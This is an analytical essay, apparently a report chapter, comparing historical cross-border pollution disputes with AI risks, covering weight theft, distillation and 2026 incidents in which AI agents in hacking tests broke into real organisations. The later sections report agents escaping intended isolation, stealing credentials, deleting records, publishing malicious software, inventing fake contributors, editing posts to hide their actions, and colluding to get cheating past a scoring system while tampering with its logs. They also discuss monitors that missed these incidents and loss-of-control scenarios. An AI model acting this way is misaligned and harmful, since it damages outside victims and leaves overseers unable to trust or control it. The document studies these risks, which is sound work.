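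India, South Africa and other countries have repeatedly objected to the EU's unilateral carbon charge on imports, and the dispute resurfaced at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes a widespread view that the charge is unfair to developing countries and limits their room to industrialise. The chapter also identifies an opportunity for producers with cheap renewable electricity, who could eventually undercut dirtier competitors in the European market.

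The charge has applied for less than a year, and it is still unclear whether it will make foreign mills cleaner. A mill can pay it and keep making dirty steel. Exporters could also send their cleanest existing steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would redirect trade without cutting emissions. More hopefully, the EU deducts any carbon price that a producer has already paid at home, so foreign governments may choose to charge for carbon themselves and keep the money.

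### Detection and market size

Stewart thought governments would find process rules far harder to monitor than product rules, and experience with the ozone treaty supports his view. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but not on a circuit board made with them. The same difficulty came up with methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers and shippers use to fumigate soil and stored crops. The OECD calls it practically impossible to verify whether a product was made with the chemical, and the treaty's members did not restrict such products.

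When outsiders did learn how foreigners produced things, they relied on people or instruments near the source. Recorders stood along the river below Trail. American officials generally visited a fishing country before certifying its turtle programme. The carbon charge relies on emissions figures from the foreign producer, which an independent verifier must check, and the EU uses its own default values if the producer supplies none. All of these methods need some cooperation from the producer or its government. The default values encourage it, because a clean mill that doesn't supply its figures may pay as much as a dirty one.

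Certifying whole countries is cheaper than monitoring thousands of boats, but it shuts out careful producers in uncertified countries, as the Appellate Body complained in the shrimp case. A country that wants to treat those producers fairly has to find out which ones they are.

Detection is of little use to an importer if the producer can do without its business. *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence* (Srivastava and Ahuja, 2002) found that the American shrimp embargo had a negligible economic effect on India, even though the United States is an enormous market. Korea's electronics industry, by contrast, relied on customers in the United States and Europe. An importer's leverage depends on how much of the producer's business it controls and whether other buyers will take the goods.

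Trail is an exception because the United States got what it wanted without threatening to stop buying lead or zinc. It relied on Canada's consent to arbitration rather than on market power, and both governments could measure the smelter's fumes. Consent also mattered in the ozone case, where money from the fund persuaded countries that had not been swayed by trade restrictions alone.

These cases are also famous partly because somebody acted. Britain's sulphur fell on Scandinavia for years without leading to anything like the Trail award, and there must be many smaller cases that nobody took to a tribunal. The famous cases refute the claim that harm from production always stays within the producing country, but they don't establish how often affected countries manage to stop it. The true rate is probably lower than these cases suggest.

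## Stolen and copied models

Smoke from the Trail smelter harmed people who lived downwind, but a stolen AI model could harm people in any country, because the thief chooses where to use it. A thief who copies the weights from the developer's computers can run them on other machines without the developer's safeguards. The thief could then use the model to break into a foreign hospital's network, for example, or to get help with a biological weapon, even if the developer had never sold anything.

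### From theft to harm

A thief who stole a frontier model's weights would get a model that is expensive to train but cheap to run. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, puts the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but companies find this harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to infer it from them.

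A developer protects the public from a commercial model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and partly by monitoring what customers ask. The developer can no longer monitor requests once a thief runs the model elsewhere. The refusals are part of the weights, but Thiergart (2025) warns in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and models, that a thief can remove them. Some copies already lack them, such as the "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic made for testing.

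A developer cannot recall stolen weights the way a carmaker recalls cars with bad brakes, because the thief has no reason to return them and can copy them onto any number of disks. Closing the security hole prevents only future thefts. Even if the police seized the thief's computers, they could not be sure that no other copy existed.

Something similar has happened with ordinary hacking tools. In 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and demanded payment. It spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly built for its own use, and that somebody had stolen and published. No country could have kept the tool out by regulating its sale, because the NSA never sold it.

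Thieves can steal a model during training, research or internal deployment, all of which can come before any sale, but they can also steal it after release, so theft is not always a harm of production. Release probably makes theft easier, because a company cannot completely isolate a model that customers are using over the internet. It could keep an unreleased model on a network with no outside connection, though the model would then be less useful to its own staff.

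### Who could steal the weights

RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
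| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop.

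The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would stop everybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

Companies rarely say which security level they have reached. The most specific public estimate comes from Thiergart, who helps lead a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards SL5. In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and starting SL3, that a few might have started SL4, and that some were well below the rest. If she was right, a determined foreign intelligence agency could probably have stolen the weights of most frontier models.

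That estimate is now a year and a half old, and developers have since described more of their precautions. But it is hard to infer a developer's security level from individual precautions. For example, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it encrypts checkpoints, but RAND's list includes some encryption of weights even at SL1. In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for the top level. It gives companies a target but doesn't show that any of them has met it.

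### What thieves have taken so far

As of early December 2026, no theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. The nearest cases are leaks, and RAND counts one, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023. Meta had already been sharing the weights with approved researchers, so the leak did not require breaking into its servers. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024.

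Other thieves have taken documents and code. eSecurity Planet reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in an AI trade secret theft case. In 2026 hackers asked $25,000 for nearly 450 of Mistral's code repositories, according to ForkLog, and Mistral confirmed that somebody had compromised its code-management system.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques that improve AI systems, some of which an employee could reveal in a short conversation. A thief who learns them still has to train a model, but may spend much less on it.

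The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that stole a model would also have little reason to advertise it. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that a country like Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, so it would normally make no money that way. It would do better to use the model quietly. But if criminals had posted a stolen frontier model online, somebody would probably have noticed.

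### Copying a model through its answers

A company can imitate a rival's model without access to its weights by training its own model on the rival model's answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It is a legitimate technique that developers often use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but American AI companies object when competitors distill their models in breach of their terms of use.

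On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning about six companies based in China: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in campaigns going back to at least late 2024. Anthropic had already accused three of the companies in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

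The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that they described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no basis in fact or law and calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

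Distillation gives the copier less than theft does, because a thief with the weights has the original model with all its capabilities. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes an April memorandum in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, but could sell similar ones for less and deliberately leave out the security measures.

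Distillation is also mainly a harm that comes from releasing a model. The copier needs the model's answers, and normally gets them by opening accounts like any other customer. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot's alleged targets included Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 for its own staff, Moonshot could not have opened accounts to use it. The remedies also apply to the service being sold. The agencies advised developers to detect suspicious use, change the answers that suspected copiers receive and share intelligence with each other. An importing country could require stricter customer checks as a condition of selling there, even if it had no say in how the developer trains or stores its models.

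But importing countries may not want to. The developer bears much of the commercial loss in its home country, while customers everywhere get a cheaper alternative. Importing countries have more reason to object to what people might do with a capable model that lacks safeguards.

### Who loses, and who gains

Unlike damage to the ozone layer, model theft may benefit some countries. A state that steals a frontier model gets a tool for its spies, its armed forces and possibly its industry. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reproduces the text of a September warning in which the agencies argue that better Chinese models strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities that China could use against the United States "and our Allies". China would presumably see the same improvement as a benefit. A neutral country might also prefer that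 two rival powers have the best AI rather than just one.

So calling theft a harm to the whole world is an exaggeration, but the argument about foreign interests does not depend on that claim. If a stolen model makes it easier to rob German companies or spy on Japanese ministries, Germany and Japan have an interest in how well American developers guard their weights, however much the thief gains. The thief could also become a victim if it loses control of its copy, as the NSA apparently lost control of its hacking tool.

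The foreign share of the harm would depend on who stole the model. Criminals after money might spread their attacks roughly in line with economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so about three-quarters of the damage would fall abroad. A state whose main rival is the United States would probably aim more of its attacks there, and the foreign share might be well under half. These are guesses, but they suggest that states, the hardest thieves to stop, may also do the largest share of their damage in the developer's own country.

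That gives the American government its own strong reason to prevent theft, and its agencies evidently worry about losing a technological lead. The developer also has a commercial reason. Foreigners can complain only about the gaps in security that remain despite these two incentives.

### How long a stolen model stays special

The harm from a theft may also be short-lived. Several companies, mostly Chinese, publish *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, and these are close behind the best closed models. Once a comparable model is freely available, the stolen one gives a thief little advantage. Nevo and colleagues accept that the right level of security depends partly on whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere.

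In the first months of 2026, the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where much of the danger lies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that recent open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

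Some commentators conclude that guarding frontier models no longer matters much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made a version of this case in June, when governments were arguing about who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos. Thiergart responds to the claim that China is catching up anyway by arguing that close rivals have more reason to sabotage each other's models. That may be true, but sabotage would mainly hurt the developer, so the argument does little to show that weak security harms other countries.

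Even a few months' lead can matter a lot in cybersecurity. When a new model can find flaws that earlier models missed, defenders need time to find and fix those flaws before attackers have the same ability. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time. If a model were stolen the day its training ended, they could have no time at all. The thief could also steal each later model, and so always have a recent one even though each would soon lose its edge.

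The published figures also understate the advantage of stealing a model before release, because they are measured from the day the closed model comes out. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview when Anthropic's staff first got it, six weeks before the announcement, and an open-weight equivalent had come out six or seven months after the announcement, the thief would have had the model for about seven and a half to eight and a half months before the equivalent was available. The advantage could last much longer if the developer never released the model. According to CyberScoop, the American agencies believe that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. If they are right, those companies can closely follow only the models they can query, and would have to match an internal model through their own research or steal it.

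The lag also affects whether the home jurisdiction will pay for better security. In the earlier example, a safeguard cost 30 and prevented harm of 100, and the home jurisdiction adopted it unless more than 0.7 of that harm would have fallen abroad. If an open-weight equivalent arrives so soon that the safeguard prevents only 50, the threshold falls to 0.4. With a foreign share of 0.6, the safeguard would then save the home jurisdiction 20 instead of 40, so it would decline to pay 30, although the world as a whole would still gain a net 20. If the safeguard prevented less than 30, it would not be worth its cost to anyone. A shorter lag therefore makes theft less harmful, but over some range it also makes the home jurisdiction more likely to neglect the remaining harm.

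Open-weight models bring their own dangers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the testers' offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. A country that fears such models is objecting to what a developer publishes, and tighter security around unreleased weights in California would not address that. Other countries have the most reason to care about that security when a stolen model would be far more capable than anything they could download, which is most likely before the developer releases it.

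## Harm done by models during training, testing and internal use

A frontier model can harm outsiders before release even if nobody steals it. The developer's staff run it as an agent, often with internet access, and it may act on someone else's computers. This was a prediction in early 2025, but by August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI had each reported it happening in their own tests.

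### The warnings of early 2025

In its January 2025 essay, METR raised concerns about internal misuse and unintended goals as well as theft. It thought most people would not want a few employees secretly deciding how to use a powerful model. It also warned that a model with unintended goals could sabotage later AI research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or gain human supporters through persuasion or coercion.

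METR wanted to keep the tests done just before release, which can stop customers from misusing a product, but it also wanted companies to tell the public more. A company that announces a model only at release has already exposed people to risks they didn't know about and never agreed to. METR conceded that secrecy has some security value, presumably because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of.

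In April 2025 Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said they expected incentives to lead companies to run their strongest models internally first. They reasoned that if a model that can do AI research helps to build a better model, which helps to build the next, the leading company pulls further ahead.

They concentrated on two dangers. The first was that a model doing a company's AI research might *scheme*, meaning covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend. The second was that a company might gain enough power from automated research to disrupt democratic institutions. The incidents of 2026 were more mundane. Most involved models that broke into other people's computers while trying to pass a test.

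### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had entered its production systems and that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had a record of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but did not know which model the agents ran on or who was running it.

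OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, when the models got past its restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on that narrow goal. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved in unsanctioned activity at about 1,200.

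OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to July 11–13 and includes more than Hugging Face's first account did. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They got administrator-level access to one computer cluster and downloaded four private code repositories and a private file from a user's account. They also proposed a change to some of Hugging Face's private source code, but it never went into use.

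According to OpenAI, the attack also involved four accounts on four other online services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the contents of the other two. One of the services was Modal, a cloud computing company, which said the agents had entered a customer's application but had not compromised Modal's platform.

The harm came mainly from a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, which is useful in a research assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the safeguards on the version customers use. A product standard could have covered that commercial version, but not the prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release. The harm would have happened even if OpenAI had never sold anything, so it counts as a harm of production.

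OpenAI was slow to realise what its models had done. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the test, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop it. A second alert on July 5 showed that agents had taken over a piece of OpenAI's internal software. OpenAI removed their access, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. It linked the break-in to its own models only on July 20, after a third alert, and said so publicly the next day. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

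Models had also used outsiders' accounts during training two months earlier. On May 13, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed on the internet. On May 26, other agents used six such credentials and set up a page on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in, and the damage seems to have been trivial. The incidents do support METR's point that trouble can start before training has finished.

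After the break-in, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised all its users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

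It is much less clear whether any of this harm crossed a border. Neither company's July announcement gives the location of the compromised servers, the staff who dealt with the attack or the users whose data and credentials the agents reached. Hugging Face has French founders and a headquarters in New York, but it could rent servers almost anywhere. Its call to the FBI does not settle the question either. Hugging Face has users all over the world, so some of those who had to replace their tokens were surely outside the United States, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with the kind of injury that led to the Trail arbitration.

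### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the network connected to the internet.

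In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It also deleted records, according to Anthropic's fuller account in September. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Mythos 5 then used to get into a database. In the third case, a research model that Anthropic did not plan to release scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

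Anthropic's July search had missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models, which had been told that they had no internet access and seemed to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. In September, it blamed the models as well. To test the first explanation, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

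Newer models do better but still perform poorly. In a simulated version of a test that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behavior on real networks, partly because the models correctly stated before each harmful action that the network was simulated.

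A rule requiring developers to isolate their tests would be enough if the only problem was an open network connection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, but OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. If training makes models reckless, people outside the company also have reason to care about how it trains them, which is harder for a regulator to check than a network connection.

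In October Anthropic reported more cases, this time from internal use as well as tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, for example, Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and obtaining data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal effects.

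One of them nevertheless upset the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random webpages on July 18 when it came to a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form suggesting it might have information about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company responded by cutting off web access in all internal tests.

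Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months, so a customer could have caused the same false tip. A product standard that made models more careful with official forms might have prevented it. The Philadelphia case is therefore weaker evidence for process standards than the break-ins, where the developers had deliberately removed safeguards included in the versions sold to customers.

### An American model in a British test

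Britain's AISI also had an incident in the last week of July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

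In the worst case, an agent tried to covertly add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 as having affected real people and organisations. The two accounts are compatible, since fake contributors can waste a maintainer's time even if the code never runs.

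This incident also makes it harder to say which country is the producing country. An American company trained the model, but AISI, a British state body, decided to connect it to the internet without its usual safeguards. An American rule about how developers run their own tests would not have applied in AISI's laboratory, but a British one could have. Any harm may have crossed from Britain to the United States, since GitHub, the website where most of this took place, is American, though AISI does not give the maintainer's nationality.

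### Who gets hurt, and who finds out

These incidents show that the way a company develops AI can harm outsiders before it sells the product, or even if it never does. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test but bore some of the consequences, which makes them an externality in the ordinary sense. The evidence for large or lasting harm is much weaker. The worst confirmed damage was stolen data, some deleted records and a lot of work for security staff.

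The evidence for harm in other countries is thinner still. The victims whose locations are public, including the Philadelphia police and the other government agencies, are all in the United States. But Anthropic did not name the organisations that its models broke into, and they are probably not all American. Suppose that 30% of the organisations a model might break into are foreign, and that Anthropic's four break-ins were independent of each other. The chance that at least one hit a foreign organisation is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The 30% is a guess, so this estimate is a reason to expect foreign victims but does not show that there were any.

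The true foreign share depends on what the models were looking for. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. Organisations with such material are probably concentrated in the United States, which would keep the foreign share down. But malicious software in a public library could reach anyone who downloads it, in any country. A future model with a broader task, such as raising money or gathering data, would have less reason to focus on organisations in the American AI industry.

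Victims also had trouble finding out what had happened to them. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not identify it. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. People downwind of the Trail smelter, by contrast, could see where the smoke came from, and both governments could measure it. A foreign government that has not noticed a break-in cannot complain until an American company tells it. Since victims may notice nothing, and Anthropic itself took seven months to find the January break-in, the known cases are a minimum.

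The developers did investigate, however, and they published embarrassing results. They have since tightened their tests. The July incidents may prove to be the worst of their kind if isolation and monitoring improve faster than the models' ability to get around them, but nobody knows whether they will improve that quickly.

### Losing control of models that do AI research

METR and Stix and colleagues worry most about a much larger harm. In their scenario, a company hands more and more of its research to a model that secretly has its own aims. The model could use its access to the company's code and computers to weaken safety research or influence how the company trains the next model. By the time anyone noticed, people might be unable to take back control.

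Some parts of that scenario have now happened, and others remain arguments about what might.

| Step | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use unreleased models for AI research | Observed | Developers have described such use |
| Models take harmful actions that nobody authorised | Observed | The break-ins of 2026 |
| Developers fail to notice in time | Observed | Nine days at OpenAI, seven months at Anthropic |
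| Models try to cover up what they did | Observed in a few cases | Edited posts in the British test |
| A model secretly pursues a lasting goal of its own | Argued | Anthropic found no such goal in its incidents |
| The model shapes its successors or escapes with its weights | Argued | Anthropic found no attempt to escape with weights |
| People cannot regain control | Argued | Developers shut down the tests in every case |

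People who accept the same facts are most likely to disagree about the fifth step. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything except the exercise they had been given, and that some tried to stop. On that evidence, they were overzealous but had no plans of their own. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. When they examined the model's internal workings, they found weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Both findings make it harder to rule out a hidden goal by reading what a model writes, though neither shows that one exists.

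AI agents may cause serious trouble even without a hidden goal. Greenblatt reports that during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents worked together for days on ways to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with its logs. If a company had agents like these check whether its next model was safe, they might produce a good score without properly checking the model, and the company would then rely on it. This extrapolates from the hacking test to research work, where the agents might behave better.

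Anthropic found that its newer systems for blocking dangerous actions as they happen would reliably have stopped such behaviour by its models. Another monitor, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the network as simulated.

OpenAI regained control within days. It had reported all work with the prototype's family of models shut down by July 23, although staff found one more version still running on July 29. Nothing suggests that the models resisted. Regaining control of a model that was trying to avoid a shutdown would be harder, particularly if the company had come to depend on it for security.

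The probability of the whole sequence depends mostly on the three steps that nobody has observed. If each has a one in ten chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all three is one in a thousand, and if each has an even chance, it is one in eight. The incidents of 2026 have made the earlier steps certain, but they provide little evidence about which estimate is closer. Even a one in a thousand chance is a serious risk if the harm is large enough.

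The foreign share of the harm would also be much higher in this scenario than in the incidents so far. Sabotage that stayed inside the company would mainly hurt the company. But if people lost control of a system that could harm everybody, the victims would be spread roughly like the world's population. About 4% of that population is American, so the foreign share would be around 0.96. Past incidents could therefore be small and mostly American even if the danger falls almost entirely on other countries, as in the earlier example of frequent accidents at home and rare disasters abroad.

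Developers' own estimates of the risk have been low. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Anthropic's models as of summer 2025 and judged the risk that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that a February 2026 assessment covering Claude Opus 4.6 reached a similar conclusion. The researchers noticed that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to deceive others when told to pursue one narrow objective at all costs, but they did not know that an early version of it had broken into real organisations the month before.

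## Dangerous capabilities and knowledge created before release

A developer can also endanger people abroad without any theft or break-in, because a new model may reveal how to attack widely used technology. Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model that finds a serious flaw in a common internet router. The model could go on to find more flaws. Its report on the router would help an attacker who had never used the model, and anyone who merely heard that the flaw existed would have good reason to look for it.

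The model's capability, the particular discovery and the knowledge that such a discovery is possible spread in different ways:

| What the developer creates | How it could reach an attacker | What ends the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | Someone steals or misuses the model, or a rival trains an equally good one | Defenders fix the flaws it could find |
| A specific discovery | Someone leaks the report or repeats it from memory | Users install a fix |
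| Knowledge that a discovery is possible | A press release, a rumour or a suspiciously hurried upgrade | Users install a fix, though nobody can withdraw the knowledge |

A capability does harm only through theft, misuse or reckless behaviour by the model, so counting it separately would count those harms twice. A discovery, however, can spread without the model. If the company deleted its weights, the report on the router would be just as useful to a criminal. The report would also exist if the company never sold anything, so any harm from it is a harm of production.

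### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had by then found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching it.

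The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had fixed those flaws before the announcement, but many of the others still had no fix. For a time, one company had detailed knowledge of a great many ways to attack software used worldwide.

For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. The hashes kept the discoveries secret, but every rival could learn from the announcement that a general-purpose model was able to find such flaws. Anthropic expected the capability to spread soon anyway.

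Anthropic also chose which organisations could use the model to search their own systems. Its eleven launch partners were all American and included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The company had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Britain's AISI also tested the model, which completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

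Most of Europe had to wait for access to the model. The Decoder reports that Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about it in April. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. In May, TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reported that American officials had blocked wider distribution on security grounds.

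Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) describes the offer as the first expansion outside the United States and Britain. On June 2 Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (Blockchain.News, 2026).

In mid-June the US government intervened again, this time with an export-control order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order cut Europe off from Anthropic's two most capable models and that the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get them back. CEPS describes the order as taking the models offline worldwide, not only in Europe. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports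 that ENISA eventually began testing Mythos 5, but not the newer version, 5.1.

Being left out of the scheme mattered little for shared software, because a fix to OpenBSD protects users in Warsaw as well as in Chicago. It mattered more for software that only one organisation uses. JPMorganChase could search its in-house programs for flaws from the start, but a European bank or tax office outside the scheme could not. Anthropic did not name the 40 other organisations, so some European institutions may have had earlier access than the public record suggests.

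### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Banks, web browsers and messaging apps worldwide rely on the same few mathematical methods to keep data private. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of these methods while testing unreleased models. They did not name the methods, explain how they found the weaknesses or give exact dates.

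The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed. The companies recommend moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, a newer set of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for these methods.

The US government was the first to hear that AI models might be able to break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. They told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with AI companies on testing, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

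On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies told the public that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the news the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

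Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA. Even a close ally therefore seems to have depended on the US government for the news. Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting the weaknesses only to that government, though it may have secretly briefed other allies.

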